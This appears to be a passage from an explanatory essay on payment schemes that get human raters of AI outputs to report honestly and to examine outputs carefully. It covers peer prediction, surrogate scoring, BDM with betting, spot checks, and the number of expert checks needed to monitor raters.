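One of their examples is the peer truth serum, which divides the reward for a match by the usual frequency of the answer. In the running example, a match on "fine" would pay $1/0.8 = $1.25 and a match on "flawed" would pay $1/0.2 = $5. An honest rater earns an average of $1.25 per output, while someone who writes "flawed" on everything earns only $1. But the rater who always writes "flawed" gets the $5 payment on 20% of outputs, compared with 8% for the honest rater. If the company judges a rater by one output and rehires her only if she earns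 $5 on it, her best strategy is to write "flawed" without looking at the output.

Zhang and colleagues therefore want honesty to give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Economists call this stochastic dominance. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever bonus or threshold the company attaches to the scores.

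A simple way to do this is to turn the score into a chance of winning a prize, as in the probability BDM. A $1.25 match becomes a 25% chance of $5, and a $5 match becomes a guaranteed $5. On an average output, the honest rater then has a 25% chance of winning the prize, compared with 20% for a rater who always writes "flawed". But the lottery adds luck to the scores, so the company needs more ratings to tell a careful rater from a careless one.

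Zhang and colleagues propose "enforced agreement" as a less noisy rule for questions with two answers. The company decides in advance how many labels of each kind to count. Suppose it will count 80 "fine" and 20 "flawed" labels in a batch of 100. If a rater writes "fine" on everything, the company changes 20 of her labels at random before comparing them with her peer's. She would then match an honest peer on about 68 outputs, fewer than the 76 or so she would match by being honest. Without the changes, writing "fine" on everything would have matched on 80.

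These results assume that the peer is honest. If a fifth of the outputs contained a table, raters who all flagged exactly those outputs would meet the quota and match every time. The rankings rule in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* also has the stochastic dominance property, under the same assumption about peers.

### What "dominant truthfulness" assumes

Some rules promise more than an equilibrium. Kong's determinant mechanism has a property called dominant truthfulness, which sounds like the guarantee that BDM gives. The mechanism counts how often two raters give each combination of labels. If both are honest in the running example, they both write "fine" on 68% of outputs and "flawed" on 8%, and the remaining 24% splits evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. The determinant of that table is

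0.68 × 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04.

The company calculates this determinant for two separate batches of outputs and pays in proportion to the product of the two results. If a rater hides half of the flaws she sees, she halves the determinant to 0.02. If her peer is already hiding half, the determinant is 0.02 when she reports honestly and 0.01 when she hides half too. A rater can't make the determinant larger in absolute value than honest reporting would, whatever rule her peer uses to report.

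That is a stronger result than an ordinary equilibrium, but it assumes that the peer treats every output in the batch by the same rule and that her labels depend only on her signal of quality. If the peer writes "fine" on everything, the determinant is zero and honesty earns nothing. If the peer reports length, honesty again earns nothing, but a rater who does the same gets a determinant of 0.25, so honesty is not the best choice. Lehmann warns against confusing dominant truthfulness with a dominant strategy, which is impossible when pay depends only on other people's reports. The mechanism also needs more outputs as the number of possible labels grows, and ten labels would require 20 outputs per rater.

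Surrogate scoring rules make a similar promise for probabilities. Suppose the company wants to pay a rater S₁ for her forecast if the output is correct and S₀ if it is flawed, but has only a peer's label. It knows that the peer writes "fine" on 90% of correct outputs and 40% of flawed ones. It can pay 1.2S₁ − 0.2S₀ when the peer writes "fine" and 1.8S₀ − 0.8S₁ when she writes "flawed". The peer's mistakes then cancel out on average. For a correct output, the expected payment is

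0.9(1.2S₁ − 0.2S₀) + 0.1(1.8S₀ − 0.8S₁) = S₁,

and for a flawed one it is S₀. If S₁ and S₀ come from a proper scoring rule, a rater who believes 0.4 should report 0.4. She doesn't have to think about her peer at all, unlike a rater who bets on a fallible checker's verdict and should report 0.6.

But the company has to know the peer's error rates, and these depend on how honest and careful the peer is. If the peer starts writing "fine" on everything while the company keeps using the old rates, the rater always receives 1.2S₁ − 0.2S₀. Under the quadratic rule, the rater then does best by reporting that every output is certainly correct.

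*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a use of surrogate scoring. Participants forecast whether published findings would hold up when researchers repeated the studies, and the organisers could pay them before anyone knew the results. For each batch of ten claims, the organisers ranked the forecasters by estimated accuracy and paid the top four $80, $40, $20 and $20. Prizes for rank can reward extreme forecasts that improve the chance of coming first even if they lower the average score, so these payments may have encouraged honesty less than the scoring rule itself would have.

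### What people do under these rules

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled experiment on whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. Participants on Mechanical Turk imagined being children who had visited one of two kinds of house on Halloween. One kind gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%; otherwise the child got gummy bears. Each player saw her own sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid her according to her claim and the other players' claims. Each group played 20 or 30 rounds, and its members saw a summary of one another's past claims but couldn't talk.

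The researchers tried four peer payments. All of them made honesty an equilibrium:

| Payment | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games ending in the commonest uninformative equilibrium | Games ending in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best paid if all claim M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% | About 5% |
| Same pay for either shared claim | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% | Under 4% |
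| Shared claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | 11% | None |
| Shared claims poorly paid | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The last two payments largely stopped players from all making the same claim, but didn't make them honest. Under the third payment, more than half used a strategy close to guessing at random. Another group received 90 cents per round whatever they claimed, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout. So removing the profitable bad equilibria wasn't enough, and paying players by comparing their claims seems to have prompted them to look for strategies they would otherwise have ignored.

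The experiment's design put peer prediction at a disadvantage in some respects. Honest players only had to copy down what they saw, which took no effort, and the instructions told players that a false claim was perfectly acceptable. The flat-pay group also played alone, without a history of other people's claims to learn from. A company could avoid some of these problems by changing each rater's peers and hiding their labels, but raters who work together for months have far more chances to learn than players in a five-minute game.

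*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that, under correlated agreement with two signals, participants who adjust their strategies with certain learning algorithms end up reporting honestly. Gao and colleagues tested different payment rules, so their results don't contradict the theorem, but we don't know whether people learn the way it assumes.

Experiments with the Bayesian truth serum look more encouraging. But Lehmann points out that most of them told participants that honesty would maximise their pay and did not explain the rule, which he calls "the intimidation method". In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the donation was hypothetical, but gave 44% when it was real. A third group, also asked about a hypothetical donation but told that honesty paid best, said 47%. Frank and colleagues found that telling people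 honesty paid best reduced false claims about coin flips and dice rolls, while showing them their scores added little.

That is good evidence that people respond to being told that honesty pays, but there is little evidence here about the effect of the formula itself, which the company could apparently leave out. Honesty pays only if the other raters are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. A rater who stays long enough to compare her labels with her pay may discover an exception, which would give her reason to distrust the company's other promises. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments tested the formula more directly. Participants saw their scores but heard nothing about honesty, and they gradually stopped claiming to recognise names that the researchers had made up.

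*Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) reports the best test of a payment rule that is explained to participants. Lehmann describes a later version of the study. Participants had to say which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could do an extra, unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box before answering. One group received a flat fee, another bet on the actual answer, and a third traded an asset tied to other participants' answers, much as in Baillon's market. The researchers explained the payments fully and didn't hint that honesty was best. The asset traders did more of the extra tasks than the flat-fee group, but fewer than those who bet on the actual answer. Doing the tasks made people more accurate.

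This is more consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues than it may seem. When people knew the truth without effort, paying them by comparing their reports led them away from it, but when finding the truth took some work, a similar payment got more people to do the work. Rating AI outputs is closer to the second case. But the marble task had no equivalent of an AI output's length, which all raters can easily see and could report instead of quality. In a second study by the same researchers, the market increased admissions of breaking infection-control guidance by 10%, but participants also said they understood the task less well. A separate study of a Bayesian market found no effect on honesty. A company that wants to try such a market should therefore compare it with a flat fee on outputs whose quality it already knows, including some long, confident answers that are wrong.

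## Getting raters to examine an output before they price it

In the marble experiment, a payment that depended on other people's answers got participants to do more work before answering. BDM gives a rater much less reason to do this work. Her best bid is an honest one given what she knows, even if she hasn't opened the file, so a company can run the mechanism correctly and still collect only honest guesses.

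### What looking is worth

Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth $0 or $10 to a rater, and she can find out which by examining it. The company draws a price between $0 and $10, with every price equally likely. If she doesn't look, her honest bid is $5 and she gains an average of 5²/20 = $1.25. If she looks, half the time she bids $10 and gains an average of $5, and half the time she bids $0 and gains nothing. Her average gain is then $2.50, so looking is worth $1.25 to her. If she values the time and effort of looking at more than that, she does best to bid $5 without looking, and that bid is truthful.

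The same figure follows from the cost of a wrong bid, (b − v)²/(2R). A rater who bids her average estimate without examining the output loses Var(v)/(2R) on average, where Var(v) is the variance of the value, its average squared distance from the mean. Here the average loss is 25/20, or 1.25.

Looking is worth less to the rater if it tells her less. The rater in the earlier example gets $10 of use from a correct output and $2 from an incorrect one. She would bid $8.40 unseen, $9.20 after seeing nothing wrong and $5.20 after seeing a flaw. The variance of her two informed bids is 2.56, so with prices up to $10, looking is worth about 13 cents. Under the probability BDM with a $20 prize, looking raises her chance of winning from 82% to 84%, which is worth 40 cents. If her time is worth $24 an hour, that covers one minute of checking, or about half a second if the company pays out on one output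 in a hundred.

People don't follow such calculations exactly. Chen and He (2017), in *Information Acquisition and Provision in School Choice*, ran a laboratory experiment on two procedures for assigning students to schools, only one of which gave students a reason to find out how strongly they preferred one school to another. Participants responded to the procedures roughly as predicted, but systematically spent too much on information. A later version of the paper (Chen and He, 2020) adds that some participants never bought any information and suggests that curiosity may matter. A company may likewise find that some raters examine outputs when it isn't worth the effort and others never examine them.

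### How the range of prices affects effort

Looking helps a bidder only if it could change whether she buys. Its value therefore depends on which prices the company might draw. For the item worth $0 or $10:

| Prices drawn | Average gain without looking | Average gain after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $10 | $1.25 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| $4 to $6 | $0.25 | $2.50 | $2.25 |
| $0 to $1 | $4.50 | $4.75 | $0.25 |
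| $9 to $10 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

A rater who would need $2 worth of effort to examine the item should do so only if the price will be between $4 and $6. She may as well buy it unseen if it is almost free, or turn it down unseen if it costs nearly $10.

*On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (Mamadehussene and Sguera, 2023) uses this idea to explain why bids shift with the price distribution. It shows that the shifts can arise if people have to make an effort to learn what they want, whereas other researchers had assumed that they require preferences that change with the context, as in Horowitz's argument. The paper also reports experimental evidence for its explanation. On this account, BDM is still incentive compatible, and the price distribution affects only how much people know when they bid.

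Examining an item more carefully doesn't necessarily change the average bid. If half the bidders discover that an item is worth $10 to them and half that it is worth nothing, the average is $5 whether they look or not. But if they are all bidding on the same AI output, and it is better than it sounds, looking will raise nearly everyone's bid. *The Role of Cognitive Costs in Eliciting Valuations*, a seminar abstract, applies a similar model to Richard Thaler's question about how much people on a beach would pay for a beer. They would pay more if the beer came from a fancy hotel than from a run-down grocery shop. The prices a bidder expects may affect how she thinks about what the beer is worth to her.

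The effort to learn one's value can't explain every effect of the price range. Horlick and colleagues found that people asked more for a $3 card when the range was wider, even though the card's value was clear. The long bidding experiment by Tymula and colleagues only partly fits the theory. They say that a likely price close to someone's first guess may make her think harder about her exact value, which would explain why such prices had the largest effect. But thinking harder should lower some bids and raise others, whereas these bids moved towards the likely price. People also seemed to settle on their values during the experiment. The standard deviation of one person's bids for one item averaged $3.46 in the first half and $2.42 in the second, yet the likely price influenced bids as much as before.

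A company can still encourage raters to look by narrowing the price range. In the running example, if it draws the lottery's chance of winning from between 40% and 90% instead of from the full range, looking is worth 80 cents, twice as much as before. If it always sets the chance at 80%, looking is worth $1.60, because a rater who hasn't looked is indifferent between the lottery and the bet at that chance. But the company then learns only whether her belief is above or below 80%. It must also know roughly what raters believe before they look, and the range it chooses may itself influence their reports.

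### How often the company carries out the sale

In *Preference Learning and Demand Forecast*, Cao and Zhang (2020) varied the chance that people would have to go through with a purchase. Working with the operator of an online football game, they let users say whether they were willing to buy a package of players at a stated price. For some users the choice was hypothetical. For others, a "yes" led to a purchase one time in 30, half the time or always, depending on the group. According to the *Online Appendix for Preference Learning and Demand Forecast* (Cao and Zhang, 2020), each user saw one of five prices, and 3,832 users made a choice. Afterwards, the researchers asked which of several footballers was not in the package, which people who hadn't looked would find hard to answer.

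In Cao and Zhang's model, the effort people put into learning an item's value to them is proportional to the chance of a real purchase times what that knowledge would be worth if the purchase were real. If the $0-or-$10 item has a fixed price of $5, knowing its value is worth $2.50 when the sale is certain, $1.25 when it happens half the time and 8 cents when it happens one time in 30. Cao and Zhang fitted the model to users whose chance of a real purchase was one in 30 or one in two, then used it to forecast what people would do when every "yes" was binding. They report that the data supported the theory and that the forecasts were useful.

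However, Drichoutis and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ahles and others that suggests small chances are enough. People in it gave statistically indistinguishable valuations whether the chance of payment was 1%, 10% or 100%. Both results may be right if people in the second study already had a good idea of what the goods were worth to them. A rater can't price a legal memo until she has read it, so her employer should worry more about the dilution that Cao and Zhang describe.

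### Honest bids with a misleading average

In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) show that a company can go wrong by relying on the average of many uninformed bids, and they propose a remedy.

The paper's running example is a survey about GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet launched. A consumer's value for GPT-5 is what she would gain by upgrading from GPT-4. She doesn't know this at first, but a week of testing the model on writing, coding or translation might give her a good idea. OpenAI wants to know what people will think of the model once they are used to it. OpenAI doesn't know how values vary across the population, how closely one person's value is related to another's, or how hard people find it to learn their own value.

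Camara and colleagues compare estimates with two standards. The higher one is the estimate the company would make if all participants knew their values and reported them truthfully. The lower one is the best guess of someone who shared the participants' initial beliefs about demand but surveyed nobody. A useful survey should at least match the lower standard, but according to their Proposition 1, estimates from BDM sometimes fall below it.

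The proof is an example in which an upgrade is worth $1 to each person with probability one half and is otherwise worth nothing to her. Finding out what it is worth to her costs more than $1, so she won't do it. Everyone also sees a free demonstration, which is either generous and impresses everybody, or strict and impresses only people to whom the upgrade is worth $1. The two are equally likely, and viewers can't tell which they are watching.

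There are four equally likely cases for each viewer:

| Demonstration | Upgrade is worth $1 to her | Upgrade is worth nothing to her |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Impressed | Impressed |
| Strict | Impressed | Not impressed |

She is impressed in three of the four cases, and the upgrade is worth $1 to her in two of those three. If she is impressed, her honest bid is therefore about 67 cents. If she isn't, she knows the upgrade is worth nothing to her and bids zero.

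After a generous demonstration, everyone bids 67 cents. After a strict one, about half bid 67 cents and half bid zero, so the average is 33 cents. But the true average value is 50 cents in both cases. A company that skipped the survey and guessed 50 cents would be right every time, while the company that ran BDM is always wrong by 17 cents. Inviting more people wouldn't help, because everyone has seen the same demonstration, so their errors don't cancel out. A confident tone or a tidy layout could bias ratings of an AI output in the same way if raters can't tell how much to trust it.

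### Adding a bet on the other bids

In the remedy, called BDM with betting, each participant first forecasts the average of the other participants' bids, then bids under the usual BDM rules. The company pays her for the forecast using a proper scoring rule, multiplied by a factor as large as it likes. It still uses the average bid as its estimate, and uses the forecasts only to set these payments.

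A participant's own bid doesn't enter the average she has to forecast, so an honest bid remains her best one whatever she has learned. The bet only gives her a reason to learn more. Camara and colleagues acknowledge that this method seems odd, because it rewards her for learning about other people when the company wants her to learn about herself.

Her own value helps her forecast the average bid because it is evidence about everyone else's bids. If a viewer in the demonstration example is impressed, investigates further and finds that the upgrade is worth nothing to her, she can deduce that the demonstration was generous and that the average bid will be high. With a large enough bonus, some impressed viewers will therefore investigate. As more of them do, the average bids after generous and strict demonstrations move closer together. If nine in ten impressed viewers investigated, the average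 would be 52 cents after a generous demonstration and 48 cents after a strict one. If all of them did, it would be 50 cents either way, and nobody would need to investigate to forecast it. In equilibrium, then, only some investigate, and a larger bonus brings the average closer to the truth.

The general argument concerns a person's error, the difference between her value and her bid. If her error is correlated with the average bid, learning her exact value would improve her forecast, and a big enough bonus makes the effort worthwhile. In equilibrium, little of this correlation can remain. Camara and colleagues prove an upper limit on it that is inversely proportional to the square root of the bonus, so the company has to quadruple the bonus to halve the limit. Individual bids may still be far from people's real values, but in the favourable equilibria the errors are nearly uncorrelated with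 one another, so they cancel out in a large enough group.

### An informed and an uninformed equilibrium

Unfavourable equilibria also exist. This example adapts another of the paper's to the item worth $0 or $10. The item is equally likely to suit 80% of people or 20%, and is worth $10 to those it suits and nothing to the others. Examining it costs $5. For simplicity, each participant forecasts a single figure and receives $30 minus $1.20 times the square of her error in dollars.

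If everyone looks at the product, the average bid is either $8 or $2. A participant who hasn't looked forecasts $5 and will be off by $3 either way. One who has looked and likes the product thinks it probably suits most people, so she forecasts $6.80. If she doesn't like it, she forecasts $3.20.

| | All the others look | None of the others look |
|---|---|---|
| Average bonus if she doesn't look | $19.20 | $30.00 |
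| Average bonus if she looks | $23.09 | $30.00 |
| Extra gain on the purchase from looking | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Total benefit of looking | $5.14 | $1.25 |

If the others look, looking is worth slightly more than its $5 cost, so there is an informed equilibrium in which everyone looks and the company learns how popular the product will be. There is also an uninformed equilibrium in which nobody looks. Everyone bids $5, which anyone can forecast without looking, and the company pays the full bonus but learns nothing. After subtracting the cost of looking, each participant is about $10.70 better off in the uninformed equilibrium than in the informed one.

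The paper's main positive result, Theorem 1, covers both equilibria. It applies when the company wants to minimise the squared distance between its estimate and the value of a consumer outside the survey, which means estimating the average value. As the number of participants and the bonus grow, BDM with betting meets the lower standard in every equilibrium and the higher standard in at least one. The uninformed average of $5 is only as good as a guess made without a survey, but plain BDM can't guarantee an estimate that good.

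A little free information may remove the uninformed equilibrium. Suppose everyone gets a hint about whether the product suits her, and the hint is right 60% of the time. People who don't look then bid $6 or $4, and the average is $5.12 if the product suits most people and $4.88 if it doesn't. Looking now improves a participant's forecast even when nobody else looks. But because the two averages are so close, the company would have to deduct about $760 per squared dollar of error, instead of $1.20, to make looking worth $5. If everyone then looked, a forecast could be off by $4.80, which would mean a deduction of more than $17,000.

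### What no mechanism can guarantee

Companies often want to know more than the average value people place on a product. Suppose one product is worth either $0 or $10 to each person, with equal probability and independently of other people, while a second is worth exactly $5 to everybody. Examining a product takes a lot of effort, and people who don't examine them bid $5 for either one, which is the correct average for both. But once people learned what the products were worth to them, half would pay $6 for the first and none would pay $6 for the second. The revenue-maximizing price is $10 for the first product and $5 for the second.

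The bids can't reveal which product is which unless participants examine the products. Betting gives them no reason to do so, because each person's own value contains no information about anyone else's. The company could instead ask participants to describe the whole pattern of demand and fine them if their descriptions differ. Because they share the same initial beliefs, they could all describe it truthfully without examining anything. But they could also all agree on a false description, and the company couldn't tell.

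Theorem 2 generalises this. If the best estimate depends on how spread out people's values are, no mechanism can guarantee even the lower standard in every equilibrium. The proof constructs two situations like these two products and shows that, under any rules, participants can behave so that the company receives the same data in both. The theorem still holds if a representative group can learn their values for free, or if people's values are at least slightly correlated. A company may therefore be able to learn how much users will value a chatbot on average, but it has no guarantee of learning what share will find it useless. A chatbot that half its users love and half can't stand may produce the same data as one that everybody finds passable.

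### Voting on one choice for everyone

Camara and colleagues extend the idea to votes, and companies often settle comparisons between answers by majority. Suppose 101 people vote on which of two versions of a model everyone should get. If each of the other 100 is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote decides the result about 8% of the time. Testing both versions might be worth $5 to her if she were choosing alone, but in this vote it is worth only about 40 cents. She also has no reason to count how much a better choice would benefit the other users.

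A third, less obvious problem is that a half-informed voter may do best to vote against her own impression. Her vote decides the result only if the others tie, and a tie might suggest that the second version is better than it seems to her.

In *majority rule with betting*, each voter also forecasts the vote share and earns a large bonus for accuracy. If the vote share is related to how much she would benefit, she has a reason to find out which version she prefers, and she can then vote for it. If it isn't, a tie would give her no information about her own preference, so she can vote as she sees fit. For technical reasons, there is also a small chance that one randomly chosen voter decides the result. Theorem 3 gives guarantees like those of Theorem 1. This simple version assumes that everyone cares equally about the outcome and learns either everything or nothing about her own preference.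 Without those assumptions, the proof uses a more complicated mechanism in which people in effect buy votes.

### When somebody else knows better

All of these results require that each person can learn her own value at some finite cost. Camara and colleagues say this could be relaxed somewhat, as long as each person is the "authority" on her own value, meaning that nobody else can get information about it that she can't. This is reasonable for a chatbot subscription, because she can use the chatbot for a week, and no expert can then overrule her about whether it was worth $6 to her.

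It is much less reasonable for correctness. Suppose raters bid for a bet that pays $1 if an output is correct, and someone will eventually settle it. In the running example, a rater who has looked bids 90 cents if the output seems fine and 40 cents if it seems flawed. But another rater may have noticed something she missed, so she is no longer the authority on what the bet is worth. If a very large number of raters look at a flawed output, 60% see the flaw, so the average bid is 60 cents. For a correct output, the average is 85 cents. The informed values would be zero for the flawed output and $1 for the correct one. No bonus can close that gap, because each rater has already learned all she can by looking.

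The averages still put the correct output first, so a company that knew these two figures could tell the outputs apart. This works because raters make their mistakes independently. It fails when only an expert who isn't among the raters would recognise the flaw, such as a wrong dosage in a medical answer that matches what most people believe. Every rater can study this wrong answer carefully, bid 90 cents, forecast an average of 90 cents and earn the full bonus.

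If the expert is absent and all the raters have access to the same sources, the authority condition may hold in a weaker sense, since no rater can find out anything that the others can't. The guarantee then covers what the raters would believe after learning all they could. This is useful when the usual problem is that raters don't open the sources, but an answer can still be wrong in ways that even informed raters don't detect.

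The company also needs a real product to sell, such as a chatbot subscription. Camara and colleagues explain that they avoid the impossibility results for peer prediction because they offer a real product as well as money. A bet on an output that nobody will ever verify isn't a real product, so a company that can offer only such bets is back to paying raters according to one another's reports.

If the company will find out whether the output was correct, it can raise the prize in the probability BDM instead of using the peer forecast. In the running example, checking the output is worth 2% of the prize to the rater, so if checking costs her $2, the prize must be just over $100, and she wins about $84 on average. The company would spend less by narrowing the range of draws.

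A real sale offers some protection against the conventions that undermine peer payments. If raters agreed to bid high for long outputs and low for short ones, their forecasts would be perfect. But each rater would make bad purchases, which she could avoid by bidding honestly, without losing any of her own bonus. Her incentive to do so is small, however. With prices up to $10, bidding $1 too much costs her five cents on average, while keeping the averages predictable may be worth several dollars to everyone.

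### Payments, numbers and the missing experiment

The theory is hard to apply directly because Camara and colleagues put no limit on what the company may spend on each participant. A fixed bonus would be enough if the company knew in advance how values are distributed and how much effort looking takes, but without that knowledge no fixed bonus is large enough for every case. They leave open what a company could achieve with limited payments.

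The guarantees also apply only as the number of participants grows without limit. In the example of the product that suits 80% of people, the average of five informed bids has a standard error of about $1.80, compared with 40 cents for 100 bids. A company could recruit a few hundred people to price access to a new model, as *PRISM-X* did, provided it honoured the sales. It could hardly do the same for each of the thousands of answers it wants rated. Dataset builders typically buy no more than five ratings per answer.

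The model also assumes that participants start with the same beliefs about how values are distributed and how hard they are to learn, and that they can work out what the others will do. Raters who see a new kind of output may have no such shared beliefs.

Camara and colleagues list an experimental test as their first direction for future work, and nobody seems to have published one yet. The nearest evidence comes from the marble task and the older study that paid online workers to think about their peers, but neither had people state what a product was worth to them. Researchers could run a direct test by offering people a subscription to an unfamiliar model under plain BDM or BDM with betting, and recording how long they try the model before bidding. They could then compare the average bid under each mechanism with what the model is worth to people who have used it for months.

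## Using a small number of trusted checks

A bet on whether an AI output is correct is worthless if nobody will ever find out. A company can fix this with spot checks, paying a trusted expert to judge a small random sample of outputs and using those judgements to set raters' pay. A rater who doesn't know which outputs the company will check has to treat each one as if it might affect their pay.

### How the checking rate changes the stakes

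Suppose the company uses the probability BDM, in which a rater states how likely an output is to be correct and can win $20, but settles the bet only for outputs it checks. The rater reports on all 100 outputs in a batch before the company picks five to check. Her best report is still her true belief, because each report affects her winnings only if the company checks that output, and in that case the usual proof applies.

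Her incentive shrinks in proportion to the checking rate, however. A rater who believes 0.4 and reports 0.6 loses 40 cents on average if the company checks every output, but only 2 cents if it checks 5%. With a prize M and a checking rate r, the expected loss from reporting x instead of q is

r × M × (x − q)²/2.

To make this loss equal to some amount L, the company needs a prize of

M = 2L / [r(x − q)²].

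For a loss of 40 cents at a 5% checking rate, the prize must be $0.80/(0.05 × 0.04) = $400, which is the original $20 prize divided by the checking rate. An honest rater earns an average of $16.80 per output whether the company offers $20 on every output or $400 on one in twenty. Checking fewer outputs therefore saves the company the expert's fee on 95 outputs out of 100, but doesn't reduce what it pays the rater.

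Getting her to look costs more. If looking costs her $2, the company needs a $100 prize when it checks everything and a $2,000 prize when it checks 5%. Fixing the lottery's chance of winning at 80% would reduce the $2,000 prize to $500.

Fines would be cheaper than prizes. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that harsh enough penalties could motivate effort even if checks were very rare, but that most real schemes can't take money from workers. A company that checks rarely therefore has to offer large prizes, and raters have to believe it will pay them.

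### Why cheap cues defeat peer payments

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that a company that wants to buy as few spot checks as possible may do better without also paying raters for agreeing with one another. Combining the two seems natural because the payments for agreement would provide most of the incentive and a few checks would keep raters honest.

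In their model, a rater can make a careful judgement of each item, which takes effort, and can also see a cue that takes no effort and is the same for every rater. Their main example is students grading one another's essays, who can see an essay's length and grammatical errors at a glance. In the simplest version of the model, the cue is unrelated to quality.

Gao and colleagues consider payment rules that work for any group of three or more raters and don't require the company to know how raters' judgements are distributed. They prove that no such rule can guarantee that honesty pays best if it relies only on raters' reports. Suppose raters agree about some cue exactly as often, and in the same pattern, as they agree about quality. Payments based only on reports are then the same for both. Reporting the cue saves the effort of assessing quality, which leaves every rater better off. The problem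 is worse when raters agree more about the cue than about quality, as in the earlier length example.

### Occasional checks and flat pay

A trusted judge's verdict depends on quality, so a rater can't match it reliably by reporting length. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using such verdicts. In both, the company checks each report with probability p and pays the rater according to how the report compares with the judge's verdict. When the company doesn't check, it uses a peer payment in one method and pays a flat sum in the other.

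With the flat sum, a rater's pay doesn't depend on what other raters write, so honesty can be a dominant strategy. She will look if the checking rate is at least

p = c/(H − N),

where c is the cost of looking, H is the average payment on a checked output if she looks and reports honestly, and N is the most she can average on one without looking.

The check itself uses a payment much like the multi-task one. The rater gains $1 if her label matches the judge's verdict on the same output, and loses $1 if her label for another output matches the verdict on a third. If the judge is always right, an honest rater in the running example gains the $1 84% of the time and loses $1 68% of the time, so she averages 16 cents per check. A rater who reports length or writes "fine" on everything averages nothing. If looking costs 3 cents, the company has to check 3/16, or about 19%, of outputs to cover that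 cost. Paying $1 for each match with the judge, with no deduction, would be much less effective. Honesty would earn 84 cents per check, only 4 cents more than always writing "fine", so the company would have to check 75% of outputs.

Now suppose the company uses the multi-task peer payment on unchecked outputs. Raters who all report length earn 50 cents on each of these, compared with 8 cents for honest raters. For honesty to leave them at least as well off, the checking rate must satisfy

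8(1 − p) + 16p − 3 ≥ 50(1 − p),

so the company has to check about 78% of outputs. A single rater whose colleagues all report length would need a rate of about 80% before she would gain by switching to honesty. The company could shrink the peer payment, but whatever it keeps still draws raters towards the shared cue.

The general theorem covers any peer payment under which reporting the cue is an equilibrium and pays more than honesty when looking takes no effort and nobody checks. When such a payment is added to spot checks, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium takes at least as much checking as making it a dominant strategy under flat pay. Gao and colleagues show that the peer payments they examined meet the theorem's conditions if each value of the cue is equally common, though payments for which raters must also give forecasts have one further technical requirement. They had already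 used spot checks with flat pay for peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that this worked well.

The model assumes that raters care only about their average earnings and treat every output the same way. They either look at an output, which takes a fixed amount of effort, or don't, and they would look if they were sure of a check. The judge may make mistakes but is unbiased and has no reason to cheat. The model also assumes that the company wants to minimise checks and doesn't mind how much it gives out in rewards, which is reasonable for grades or badges but not for wages. An employer willing to multiply the check payment by ten could cut the 19% to 1.9%.

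Xu and colleagues view peer payments more favourably, based on how much money it takes to sustain a given level of effort when the company pays raters by rank. They measure a peer payment's strength by the share of tasks a company would have to check to motivate raters equally well. In a simulation in which 50 raters each did 50 tasks, several peer payments performed almost as well as checking half of the tasks, which would save a lot of money for a company whose checkers are expensive. However, the simulated raters always report what they see, and the analysis asks only whether one of them would gain by working slightly less while the others carry on. It therefore can't show whether the group would start rating length instead of quality, which is the danger that Gao and colleagues describe.

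A company can also let the reports influence which outputs it checks. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) analyses a scheme in which the chance of a check depends on what a student reports and how many others report the same. A student earns nothing unless a teaching assistant checks her report. A company could use this scheme to check more often when all five raters write "fine". It would have to balance the checking rates carefully, because if only checked reports can earn money, raters will prefer the label that leads to more checks.

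### How many ratings an expert must inspect

Companies often use checks to judge a rater's work as a whole and decide whether she gets a bonus. How many checks this takes depends on how clear the right answers are, and with preference ratings, careful people may disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, estimates how many preference ratings an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful on, say, 80% of items and guesses on the rest. For three of four datasets, the estimate was between 100 and 500, even for an ideal inspector who knew what share of people would prefer each answer. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week and experts have to inspect several hundred of them, the company saves little compared with hiring the experts to do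 the rating.

Disagreement among careful people weakens the evidence from each check. Suppose careful people choose the more popular answer 90% of the time. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert on 82% of items, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 75.6%. Telling them apart by counting agreements, with a 5% risk of error each way, takes about 440 checks. If careful people choose the more popular answer only 70% of the time, the agreement rates are 58% and 56.4%, and telling the raters apart takes about 10,000 checks.

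Liu and colleagues' alternative avoids this problem. It gives a rater some items twice and counts how often she repeats her answer. If a careful rater repeats her answer 95% of the time, a rater who is careful on 80% of items repeats hers 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart. But the calculation assumes that careless raters guess at random instead of giving the same answer every time.

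Liu and colleagues compare two contracts. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra sum for passing a test, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the rater's average score. Under both, the company does worse than it would if it could see the rater's quality directly. With n monitored items, this shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for linear pay. If these rates held exactly, going from 100 monitored items to 400 would cut the shortfall by 75% under linear pay but only 56% under the bonus. A rater who faces a pass mark can reduce her effort until she is just above it, and a more accurate test lets her do this with less risk of failing.

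The shortfall arises because the model's raters dislike risk. If they cared only about average earnings, a single check with large enough stakes would suffice. A $400 prize on one output in twenty keeps reports truthful, but it also makes raters' earnings riskier, so a company may have to pay them more to accept the job.

### Choosing the test items

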